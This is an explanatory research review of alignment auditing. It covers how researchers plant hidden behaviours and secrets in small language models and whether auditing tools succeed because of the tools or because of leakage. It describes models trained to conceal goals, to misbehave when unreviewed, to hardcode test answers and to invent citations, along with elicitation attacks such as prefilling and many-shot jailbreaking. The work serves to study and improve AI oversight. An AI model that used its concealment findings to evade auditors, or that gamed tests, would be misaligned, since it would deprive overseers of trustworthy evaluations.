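# Small models that leak planted secrets, and how to tell leakage from the success of an auditing tool

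## Planted secrets and the two explanations of a successful audit

Alignment auditing is the search for behaviour, goals or knowledge that a language model has but does not show. Developers audit their most capable models before release, mostly by prompting the model and reading its replies, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Nobody knows beforehand what an audit should find, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have hidden something themselves. These models are usually much smaller than the ones developers audit before release.

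In one such audit, described in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters, to play a guessing game. The model gives hints about the word "gold" (pirates chase it, alchemists hoped to make it from lead) but never says the word, which appears in neither its prompt nor its training conversations. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, gets one guess. From the hints alone, it names the secret word in 42% of trials, averaged over gold and two other words. When it also sees what the researchers read out of the first model's middle layers with a technique called the logit lens, it succeeds in 84%, and the difference is credited to the technique.

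A result like this has two possible explanations. The model may have hidden the word well, and the tool was strong enough to find it. Or the model may have leaked the word, in its hints or in some trace that training left in its internals, so that almost any reasonable tool would have found it. The 42% shows that the hints gave away a good deal, but it doesn't show where the other 42 points came from, and both explanations may be partly right.

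Whether an audit succeeded because of leakage or because of the tool matters when somebody uses the tool on a more capable model that conceals better. A score that came from the tool's strength should largely carry over to that model, but one that came from leakage may not carry over at all. For the original model the distinction hardly matters, since the auditor has the secret word either way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem while building *AuditBench*, a suite of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Their freshly trained models often confessed when asked, which they call "an unrealistic property" for results meant to generalise to models that might hide misalignment competently.

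### How researchers plant a secret

Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the guessing game, the examples were 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints and 150 in which it refuses a demand for the word, mixed with ten times as much unrelated chat. Other researchers fine-tune on invented documents, such as news articles or evaluation reports, that describe a model with the behaviour they want to plant.

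Researchers commonly fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are cheap. The original weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, training learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model then computes with

W + (α/r)·BA

where the rank r is small and α sets the strength of the change. With d = k = 4,000 and r = 16, the rank that Cywiński and colleagues used for the guessing game, the adapter has 128,000 adjustable numbers against 16 million in W. A planted secret is therefore a compact change to a model that otherwise stays as it was, and anyone who has the original can compare the two.

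A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known property. The term comes from biology, where philosophers have asked how such organisms represent other systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). The same question applies to the language models. The planted secret is the fact, instruction, goal or habit that researchers trained the model to have and not to disclose. Examples in Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* include secret loyalties and deliberate underperformance on tests.

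Planting a secret lets researchers check an auditor's report against a known answer. When a behaviour occurs naturally, nobody can tell whether an auditor who reports nothing has missed something or is right. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow randomly drawn decision rules, for instance on whether to buy a car given ten attributes, so that they knew which attributes and thresholds drove every answer. They put the rules into the weights because a tool could have read them directly from a prompt.

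An answer key is of little use if the model never learned the secret. Researchers need separate evidence of possession, here meaning that the model has the secret and acts on it. Cywiński and colleagues asked their model to think of any word and give a hint. A second model then rated how clearly the hint pointed to the trained word.

### The auditor's tools

The auditor, a person or a model, can always talk to the model organism. An auditing tool is a technique used in addition to that conversation. Black-box tools use only the model organism's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output.

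Prefilling is the simplest black-box tool. The auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Whether the model refuses depends heavily on how the reply begins, so an opening that starts to reveal a secret may lead the model to reveal the real one.

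The logit lens is a white-box tool. Text passes through a stack of layers, and after layer ℓ the model holds an activation vector h at each position. At the end of the stack the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix U, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that last step early:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

The result is a list of the words that the model would favour if it stopped at layer ℓ. A model that gives coherent hints about a word has to represent the word somewhere, and the word may appear in the middle layers even if the final layers suppress it. In the first version of the guessing game, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, found that the probability of the secret word "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37 while the model was hinting.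 The peaks often occurred at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as "a" and "the". The researchers chose layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the whole reply and excluded the tokens that the model had written.

Sparse autoencoders read the same vectors differently. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features" out of many thousands, and many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. An auditor cannot look at all of them. Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

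score(f) = (average activation of f at selected tokens of the prompt) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of general text on which feature f is active. A feature that fires on everything scores close to zero.

The other tools in use fit into a table.

| Tool | Access | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| User persona sampling | Black-box | Has the model write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy may not apply |
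| Text completion | Black-box | Supplies raw text with no chat formatting and reads the continuation |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Black-box | Fills the prompt with dialogues in which an assistant gives up secrets |
| Scaffolded tools | Black-box | Has a helper model write many varied prompts for prefilling, persona sampling or text completion |
| Fuzzing | White-box | Adds random noise to the activations and reads the replies |
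| Steering | White-box | Adds a chosen direction to the activations, for example one that separates honest from dishonest answers |
| Activation differences | White-box | Subtracts the original model's activations from the model organism's and decodes the remainder |
| Activation oracle | White-box | Questions a second model, trained for the purpose, about what an activation represents |
| Jacobian lens | White-box | Uses a logit lens with a correction for the way representations change between layers |
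| Gradient attribution | White-box | Measures how strongly each part of the input influences the answer |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Permission to train the model | Trains a small random share of the weights on examples of a suspected behaviour and watches how readily the model picks it up |

### Scoring an audit

How to score an audit depends on the secret. If the secret is a single word, the auditor's guess is either right or wrong. In another experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, the secret was the user's gender, which a blind guess gets right half the time. Longer secrets need a judge, usually another model. Sheshadri and colleagues have an investigating model work through a long conversation and submit ten predictions. A judge model then decides whether any of the ten captures the hidden behaviour, and the process is repeated 16 times for every pairing of model and tool. Zhong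 and colleagues test whether the auditor can predict the model's decisions on new inputs, rather than asking it for a description. Percentages from these schemes can't be compared with one another, because an auditor allowed ten predictions is more likely to succeed than one allowed a single guess.

Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is the auditor's success rate with a tool minus its success rate without it, at equal effort. In the audit that opened this section, the uplift was 42 points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same measure but says it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours transfers to behaviours that arise on their own.

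Subtracting the tool-free score removes some of the leakage. Zhong and colleagues give the underlying worry a name, the elicitation confounder: many evaluations never check whether prompting alone would recover the secret, so an apparent gain from a white-box tool may reflect nothing more than better questioning. They also put a ceiling on the gain. Let D be the questions and answers that the auditor has seen, V the explanation that the model gives of itself, W the output of the tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Write Acc for the best accuracy that any auditor could reach with the evidence in brackets, plus the new input itself. Then

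Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the answer beyond everything else the auditor has. If the model's own words already give away the rule, that quantity is zero and even a superb tool shows no uplift. The experiments came out accordingly. With models trained to explain themselves faithfully, plain prompting matched or beat every white-box tool, while with models that gave no explanation or a false one, gradient attribution added three to five percentage points.

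The tool-free score cannot account for a leak inside the model, though, because an auditor who only chats with the model never sees it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a single narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the shift reveals the subject. A tool that picks up this shift gets full credit for improving on the tool-free score, but it might not do as well on a secret that entered the model another way. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained the same three harmless quirks into small models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the quirks showed about equally often. They still found that the success of white-box tools varied widely with the training method.

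### Capacity, incoherence and leakage

Researchers can separately observe whether a small model is weak, whether it rambles, and whether it leaks its secrets. The claim that small models leak because they ramble, and ramble because they are weak, treats these three properties as one.

In the experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, capacity, meaning what a model of a given size can do at all, limited which secrets a model could hold and which an auditor could read. They could plant a word or the user's gender in a nine-billion-parameter model. Their remaining secret was an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. They used a 70-billion-parameter model for that secret because the model had to decode the instruction to obey it. For the same audit, they picked an eight-billion-parameter auditor because it could not decode Base64. Keeping a secret is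 a separate ability, and in the first version of the guessing game the nine-billion-parameter models never revealed their word in response to a plain question.

Incoherence means that a model contradicts itself, repeats itself or loses track of what it was saying. Leakage means that the secret appears in the model's outputs or internal traces under conditions where a competent concealer would not disclose it. Some authors define leakage more narrowly. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a model leaks only if its output contains a complete 16-character secret, in plain text or Base64. Szablewski and colleagues use the word for a quirk that appears on topics that should not trigger it, and they grade coherence separately.

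Making a model less coherent can cause it to leak its secret. When Cywiński and colleagues added noise to the activations of the model whose planted secret was the user's gender, the auditor's success rate rose from 50% to 57%, and sampling more randomly raised it to 60%. They attributed the improvement mainly to less coherent text, which sometimes contained a clue such as an emoji typical of one gender. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the effect is slight.

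Leakage also occurs in fluent text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave leading commercial and open models a secret word in the prompt, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but a model whose secret was "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument of glowing wood. A reader model that had to pick which of two stories went with a given word was right up to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. The test for a complete secret in the output would have flagged none of these stories. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models that correctly refuse to reveal a secret still leak information about it in their ordinary replies. In both studies the secret was in the prompt, not the weights, so the results show that fluent models can leak, but not how often model organisms do.

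A damaged model's secret may also be harder to detect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models that produce the same false facts about baking at about the same rate, around 71% of the time. One of them becomes repetitive in ordinary chat, and the logit lens turns up words related to the secret less often in that model. Across 19 such models, all built on a one-billion-parameter base, the logit lens worked better the more general knowledge the model had kept (a rank correlation of 0.76). This is a correlation for one tool at one small size, but it is enough reason not to assume that a model with degraded output will also reveal its secret.

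### What a tool that exploits leakage is good for

There is nothing wrong with exploiting a leak. The stories about violins suggest that even quite capable models leak, and if deployed models do, auditors should want tools that collect what leaks. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which way of training a model organism best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, so a tool that succeeds only on leaky model organisms may turn out to be the useful one.

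The mistake is to infer that the tool would also work on a model that does not leak. With prefilling, Cywiński and colleagues' auditor scored above 90% on two of their three kinds of secret. Kane and colleagues tried five prefilling attacks and five persona attacks on models that misbehave only when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) indicates that nobody will review the replies. The bad behaviour appeared about as often in control models that did not have it, so the auditor learned nothing from the attacks. Someone who had seen only the first result would have wrongly expected prefilling to work here too. However, the comparison can't isolate leakage as the cause, because the two studies' models differ in more than how well they conceal. A behaviour that needs a trigger may not be active during the attack.

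An auditing method's failures on model organisms may generalise to real audits better than its successes do. Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that struggles to find simple planted rules under favourable conditions is unlikely to solve the harder problem of a real audit. That seems right if the model organism is the easier target, but the damaged models of Wang and colleagues show that we can't assume it is.

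## Why a planted secret leaks: limited capacity, narrow training and general damage

A planted secret can leak because the model isn't capable enough to keep it. It can also leak because the training examples were so similar that their subject now affects everything the model computes, or because training damaged the model in ways unrelated to the secret. These causes need different remedies and leave different signs, so someone with a leaky model organism can often tell which cause is responsible.

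### Limited capacity

Keeping a secret takes several abilities. The model that gives hints about "gold" has to remember the word and use it to give accurate hints. It has to recognise even indirect questions about the word, such as a request for a rhyme with "cold" or for the answer's chemical symbol. It also has to withhold the word on every turn while still writing something relevant. A failure at any of these points can disclose the secret. For example, a model that doesn't recognise the request for a chemical symbol as a question about its word will answer it, because its chat training taught it to be helpful.

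Small lapses add up over a conversation. If a model slips with probability q on each turn, and the slips are independent, it gets through n turns without disclosing anything with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

A model that leaks its secret on one turn in a hundred will leak it in about 40% of fifty-turn conversations, compared with about 5% for a model that leaks on one turn in a thousand. These figures are rough, because real leaks probably cluster on particular kinds of question. Still, a modest difference in reliability between a small model and a large one could become a big difference over a long audit, which seems the best reason to take limited capacity seriously.

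If limited capacity is the cause, disclosures should become more frequent as the questions get more indirect and the conversation gets longer, and rarer when a larger model receives the same training. The model should also do poorly on comparable tasks that involve no planted secret, such as following another standing instruction for fifty turns. Limited capacity would not explain a trace of the secret in the model's activations at the first word of an unrelated text, because nobody has asked the model anything yet.

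There is little direct evidence that small models lack the capacity to keep a trained secret. The closest test uses a word that the model chooses itself. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) had four open reasoning models pick a word privately and answer guesses about its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed word. A model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed and had not given that word away earlier. In a second task, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, and the player asked about symptoms.

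The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed, first with only the visible conversation and then with a short private note, which a fixed procedure had the model rewrite every turn.

| Model | Hangman, conversation only | Hangman, private note | Patient, conversation only | Patient, private note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 76 | 2 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 98 | 26 | 96 |
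| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 92 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 100 | 14 | 56 |

The failures without a note occur because chat interfaces discard a model's private reasoning between turns, so the model writes each reply from the visible conversation alone. Suppose the board reads "cra_e" and the player guesses N. The model must fill in the letter if its word is "crane", but not if it is "crate". Nothing in the conversation records which word the model chose, so it draws its reply from the same probability distribution in both cases. No single distribution can give the right reply for both words, and Baldelli and colleagues turn this argument into a proof that covers models of any size.

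The proof doesn't apply to a planted secret because the secret is stored in the weights, which stay the same on every turn. A fine-tuned model therefore has a private store that the Hangman hosts lacked. This is presumably why a nine-billion-parameter model could keep giving hints about one trained word, while a model more than twenty times its size couldn't stick to a word it had chosen itself. Holding the secret thus seems to be the easiest part for a small model. It is more likely to leak because it fails to recognise disguised questions or to suppress the answer, and the Hangman games hardly test either ability.

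In the games, size may matter once the model has somewhere to keep its secret. With the private note, the larger model in each family did better on both tasks, which Baldelli and colleagues attribute to greater skill at using tools. This pattern didn't hold when the models kept all their private reasoning instead. The larger GPT-OSS model then did worse than the smaller one, at 82% against 94% in Hangman and 54% against 66% as the patient, while the larger Qwen3 model still did better. Even the smallest of these models has more parameters than most model organisms. The model that most often blurted out its secret was Qwen3 32B as the patient, and the researchers suspect that safety training had made it favour openness. If they are right, the problem was the model's disposition, which more parameters wouldn't necessarily change.

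When the secret is in the prompt, a more capable model may even be worse at keeping it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, eight proprietary models had to protect a number while answering harmless requests, and the more capable ones leaked more. They avoided the protected digits so consistently that the avoidance revealed the digits, whereas GPT-5.4 nano was one of the two most resistant models. *Can You Keep a Secret?* also reports that leakage rises with model size in two model families. Neither result is about trained secrets, but both make it risky to assume that a weaker model leaks more.

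### Narrow training

Suppose a model is trained on 40,000 documents, all about an odd way of baking cakes. It can lower its prediction error on them by representing baking all the time, whatever the text, and no document in the set penalizes this. After training, the model still represents baking when the text is about football or tax law. Anyone who also has the original model can subtract one model's activations from the other's and find baking in the difference, which exposes the secret even if the trained model never reveals it in its answers.

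The main evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which covers 33 model organisms built on seven models with between one and 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the organisms learned a false fact from invented documents, for instance about cake baking or the approval of a drug. Six were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, which made them more widely misaligned. One was trained only on sequences of numbers and developed a preference for cats. The last six play the guessing game with the words "smile", "leaf" and "gold". Only these six were trained to withhold anything, so failed secrecy training can't explain the traces in the other 27.

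#### Reading the difference

Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its original on the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the training subject. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For token position j the difference is

δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)

and they averaged it over all the texts, which gives a vector δ̄ⱼ for each position. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text. What remains is whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the input, and since the texts have nothing to do with cakes, any sign of cakes must come from the training.

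The researchers turned the vector δ̄ into words in several ways, including the logit lens and a method called Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt of repeated items (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?) and replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄. The prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, so the model continues with words for whatever the inserted vector represents. Because the items in the prompt can also affect the result, the researchers used three different prompts and kept only words that ranked high in all of them. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top twenty words were relevant to the training subject across the organisms.

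The researchers also steered the organisms by adding a multiple of δ̄ at every position while the models answered everyday requests. They used the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. The model with the false baking facts was asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". The model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request by recommending high-growth stocks.

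#### How much an auditor gains

To check that they weren't reading meaning into noise, Minder and colleagues gave an auditor, GPT-5, the top words for the five positions and one steered and one ordinary answer to each of twenty prompts. They didn't tell it what the training was about, and it could put up to five questions to the organism and the original. Comparison auditors received only ordinary answers but could ask up to fifty questions. A grader model scored each auditor's description from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades over five runs. For the false facts, a description had to identify the general topic to earn a 2 and specific details to score higher.

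| Auditor | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An auditor that asked no questions did about twice as well as one that asked fifty. The black-box auditors did very well only on the guessing-game organisms, which openly talk about the game. In a single run, the researchers replaced the auditor with a weaker version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering. The black-box score fell to 12%, while the score with activation differences was 97%. A weak auditor could probably score this high because the secrets were easy to find, so the organisms account for a good deal of the score.

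The trace isn't a side effect of low-rank adapters. When Minder and colleagues retrained three of the models by adjusting all the weights, the trace was slightly stronger. The auditor also doesn't need the exact model from which the organism was made. When the researchers instead subtracted the activations of an earlier version, from before the developer's chat training, the difference also contained the effects of that training, but the auditor identified the false facts about as well as before.

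Chat training alone left little or no trace in the three models tested. Models adapted to a broad field, such as biomedical images or food, fell in between, with a weak but partly readable trace. So the trace is stronger when the training data is more uniform, which makes the 91% result hard to extend to a released model. Whatever a developer's long and varied training instils, deliberately or not, is unlikely to show up in the first five tokens of every text.

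#### The test for overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace is a form of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned something that helps on its training documents and hurts elsewhere. They tested this by removing the trace and watching the prediction error. At every token they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

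h̃ = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P picks out the component of a vector in the direction of δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. If the fine-tuned activation measures 5 along that direction and the original measures 1, the repaired activation measures 1 there and is otherwise unchanged. The effect of the trace on a set of texts is then

Δ = (error with h̃) − (error with h(fine-tuned))

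If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the fine-tuning documents harder to predict (Δ > 0) and ordinary text easier to predict (Δ < 0).

The researchers ran the test on three models with between one and two billion parameters, averaging over three false facts. On the fine-tuning documents, Δ was clearly positive for all three. On ordinary text, it was negative for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as predicted, but slightly positive for Gemma 3 1B. Replacing comparison directions, taken from differences between randomly chosen tokens, had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama but a noticeable one in Gemma. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that any replacement disrupts the model, which hides the effect they were looking for. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves only two small models as evidence for the overfitting account's claim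 of harm on ordinary text.

#### Mixing in unrelated data

If uniform data causes the trace, less uniform data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to two ordinary web texts per document. Adding just one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With one web text per document, no auditor averaged a grade above 2. With two, the steered replies were barely more similar to the training documents than normal replies were, and the trace contributed roughly half as much to predicting those documents as before. A few telltale words remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio.

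Adding web text to the training data may make the model learn the secret less well. The researchers measured belief in the false fact by averaging three tests: a multiple-choice question, an open question graded by a judge model, and a comparison in which the model sees the true and false accounts and reasons about which is more likely. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text eliminated the trace but also lowered the belief score. The score fell much less in the other two models. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief. The researchers also tried blocking the direction of δ̄ during training, which reduced the trace only modestly.

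When a tool stops working on Llama 3.2 1B after mixing, the trace may have gone, or much of the secret may have, and the tool's score doesn't show which. Anyone who uses mixing to build a harder test therefore has to measure possession of the secret again afterwards. But when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated chat into the training of the misaligned organisms, the misaligned behaviour persisted with only minor changes. The trace shrank in these models too, but an auditor who used it still outperformed the black-box auditor with fifty questions. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the secret. The guessing-game model's training data was already mostly unrelated chat, which should have weakened any trace of this kind.

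Narrow training is the likely cause when a model otherwise behaves normally but the subject of the secret appears in its activations on unrelated text, starting with the first tokens. This trace should fade as unrelated data is added to the training mix, even if the model still has the secret. It should also appear in model organisms that were not trained to conceal anything.

### General damage

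Fine-tuning changes weights that many abilities depend on. If planting a secret makes a model worse at following instructions in general, the model may also become worse at following an instruction to keep the secret. A damaged model may also respond to an ordinary question by reciting the documents it was last trained on, and in a model organism those documents often describe the secret.

Arcadia Alignment tested for such damage in existing organisms, comparing each with the model from which it was made. Most still did well on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a developer who stopped there would have noticed nothing. But they followed instructions considerably less well, and their perplexity on web text rose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

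perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens))

A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would score 10. No organism came close to its original model across the whole set of tests.

The organisms' preferences also became less coherent. Arcadia measures this with a score called μ-decisiveness, which rises with general ability among ordinary models of the same family. Almost every organism scored well below its original model. For the misaligned organisms, the score fell at every size, though it fell less where the original had a low score. Reasoning suffered as well. Qwen3 14B normally reasons in a marked-off block before it answers, but after AuditBench's training to defer to users, it used the block correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%.

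The clearest link between damage and disclosure comes from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen organisms in AuditBench that learned their quirks from invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, and a fictional laboratory, Nexus. Arcadia collected 18,584 completions without the system prompt that sets up the PRISM-4 role, and 15.2% of them mentioned one of the two names. In a sample of 300 such completions, Arcadia classed 41% as complete non sequiturs because the prompt had nothing to do with AI, technology or the model's identity. About half of the non sequiturs also presented the hidden quirk as documented fact.

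Multiplied together, these rates imply that the model revealed its secret in answer to an unrelated question in roughly 3% of all completions. If each completion carried the same risk, an auditor who asked fifty questions like Arcadia's would have about a four in five chance of seeing at least one such leak without using any auditing tool. The rate surely differs between model organisms, however, and the study is an informal note on two to three weeks of exploratory work.

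Several readers disputed the diagnosis. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained its models without reasoning, because a model that reasons is harder to make robust against attempts to extract its secret. For Qwen they had written a new chat format with no place for reasoning, which "probably explains" the broken blocks. Another reader agreed that training on empty reasoning can badly damage a reasoning model. This reader could not prevent Qwen3 32B from losing its reasoning completely when training all the weights, and training low-rank adapters sometimes made its reasoning odd. The training format therefore seems to account for the reasoning failures, but they are real failures in a fairly large model.

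One commenter thought μ-decisiveness might point to something real but found the other arguments that the models are broken weak. In the commenter's view, the quirks are intentional but too salient for a test of auditing. They compared this to how salient Claude's identity is in Claude. They added that such salience is not a problem for model organisms built for other purposes, such as studying emergent misalignment.

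This objection seems largely right about the 15.2% figure. Minder and colleagues found that the subject of training intrudes everywhere in a model's activations, and a model that brings up PRISM-4 in an unrelated conversation shows the same pattern in its text. Narrow training can explain this even if the model isn't damaged. It explains the lower instruction-following and higher perplexity less well, because they appear in tasks unrelated to the quirk. The developer also said that the team's core results rest on its Llama models and that it made little use of the Qwen ones, so the 15.2% figure applies to organisms that contributed little to AuditBench's published scores.

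A small team of independent researchers reported in the same discussion that many other public model organisms leak in a similar way, including ones whose behaviour needs a trigger. The team has an organism continue a large number of short openings, then ranks the continuations by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. Text that reveals the planted behaviour very often appears in the top 10 or top 100, sometimes as a word-for-word training example. An auditor given these continuations detected AuditBench's behaviours at an average rate of 0.73, better than with any other tool evaluated so far, according to the team's then unfinished revision. The team considers this a warning about the organisms, since a future deceptive model would have no such leak and the tool's score would be misleading.

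Attributing a leak to general damage requires evidence that the model also lost abilities unrelated to the secret. It should be worse than the original model at following unrelated instructions, predicting ordinary text or reasoning, and the leak should shrink when gentler training restores these abilities. Damage alone doesn't guarantee a leak, as the repetitive baking model of Wang and colleagues showed.

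### Which cause concerns size

Of these causes, only limited capacity is directly about model size. Narrow training is a property of the data, so researchers can strengthen or weaken the trace without changing the number of parameters. When Minder and colleagues added web text to the training of three small models, their auditors stopped finding the false facts. They also found readable traces in models of up to 32 billion parameters, with no consistent difference between models after allowing for other factors. General damage depends on the intensity and format of the training, and it can affect larger models too, as it did for the reader whose Qwen3 32B lost its reasoning.

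In practice, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effects of narrow training and general damage. Small models take little compute to fine-tune, so researchers do much of their quick, narrow training on them. A survey of public model organisms could therefore find that the small ones leak more even if size had no effect. The same training may also do more harm to one model than to another. When Minder and colleagues mixed a little web text into the training data, Llama 3.2 1B lost much more of its false facts than Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size. So even when two models of different sizes get identical training, a difference in leakage could come from the model family.

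Suppose that a model with one billion parameters discloses its secret in half of all conversations, and one with 70 billion does so in a tenth. Before attributing the difference to the small model's limited capacity, one would have to rule out narrow training and general damage. Both models would need to come from the same family, be trained on the same documents with the same share of unrelated text, and still have the secret. They would also need to be about as close to their originals in following instructions and predicting ordinary text. If the small model were more damaged, the finding would be that small models are easier to damage, which gentler training might fix.

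## Measuring how well a secret is kept, and correcting the audit score for it

Researchers can compare how much models leak by measuring each model's secret-keeping rate, which is the share of tool-free probes on which a model that possesses the secret does not reveal it. A probe is one attempt to elicit the secret through ordinary conversation. Before probing, researchers have to check that the model possesses the secret. They also have to measure how often a model without the secret would seem to confess it, and they should report the secret-keeping rate with an uncertainty interval. They can then use a simple formula to calculate how much of an audit's score depends on leakage.

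### Testing possession

A model that never learned its secret can't leak it, so Kane and colleagues tested whether the models had learned theirs when they screened 13 AuditBench models for their own experiments. AuditBench's developers had built these models by training Qwen3 14B on example conversations that showed the planted behaviour, then training it not to confess the behaviour. Kane and colleagues gave each model trigger prompts, which describe situations where the behaviour should appear, and matching prompts without the trigger. One model withholds help that could harm animals. Its trigger prompts include a question about setting snap traps for rats in a garage, and the matching prompt is about a water leak in the garage. Another model gives only praise to researchers at Anthropic, and its matching prompt is the same except that the user works at OpenAI. A judge model rated how strongly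 each answer showed the behaviour.

The researchers preregistered two criteria, which means that they fixed them in advance and couldn't loosen them later to keep a convenient model:

- The model organism must show the behaviour in more than 50% of its answers to trigger prompts.
- The gap between its rate and the original Qwen3 14B's rate must have a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is above 20 percentage points.

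The 50% threshold requires the model to act on its secret most of the time when it has the chance. On its own, this threshold would let through a model that behaves just as the original did. If the original praised weak work in 75% of its answers and the model organism did so in 80%, there would be little reason to think the planting had worked. The 20-point threshold excludes such a model.

Because the 20-point threshold applies to the lower end of the interval, a large gap measured on a handful of prompts isn't enough. Kane and colleagues computed the interval by bootstrapping. They resampled each model's answers with replacement, keeping the number of answers the same, and recomputed the gap. They did this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the gaps. Suppose a model organism shows the behaviour in 70% of its answers and the original in 30%. With 50 answers from each model, the interval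 runs from about 22 to 58 points, so the model organism passes. With 30 answers from each, the interval starts at about 17 points, so the model organism fails.

Seven of the 13 models passed. Their planted behaviours were scepticism about AI regulation, protecting animals, praising Anthropic's researchers, inventing citations, encouraging emotional attachment, defending the dignity of objects, and hardcoding the answers to programming tests. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, or slip messages about AI welfare into synthetic data.

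Sheshadri and colleagues reported that all their target models showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model. They tested each one on 50 scenarios and counted the answers that a judge rated at least 5 out of 10. Their result is compatible with six Qwen models failing the screening, because "more strongly" is a much easier standard to meet, and their comparison used the 70-billion-parameter Llama versions. But if a tool finds nothing in one of those six Qwen models, that is little evidence about the tool.

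A model can also fail the screening even though it has its secret. One that favours Russian interests subtly, as its developers intended, may do so in fewer than half of its answers. The original Qwen model may flatter users so often that a model trained to flatter can't exceed its rate by 20 points. Thresholds like these select for overt secrets, so conclusions about tools tested on the models that pass apply mainly to overt secrets.

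### Silence and the inability to report

A model can act on a secret without being able to describe it. When it then fails to reveal the secret to an auditor, it looks like an excellent secret-keeper even though it is concealing nothing. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) gives an example, in which models learned to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Fine-tuning raised compliance from 4% to 90%, while the models' score for reporting their constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

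Some AuditBench models may have the same problem. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, point out that before any secrecy training, the models trained on documents about their behaviour readily described it, while the models trained on example conversations rarely did. Prasanna and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversation-trained models aren't aware of their own quirks. They also suspect that KTO, a form of secrecy training that penalises confessions directly, removed much of this awareness from other models. The Qwen models that Kane and colleagues screened had gone through both conversation training and KTO. So the seven that passed have the behaviour but may be unable, rather than unwilling, to confess it.

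Measuring the confession rate before the secrecy training helps researchers interpret a low rate afterwards. If the model described its secret before that training and no longer does, it at least had something to conceal. If it never described the secret, the low rate is uninformative. After any further training, researchers should also retest whether the model has the secret, because such training, including training for honesty, can remove it.

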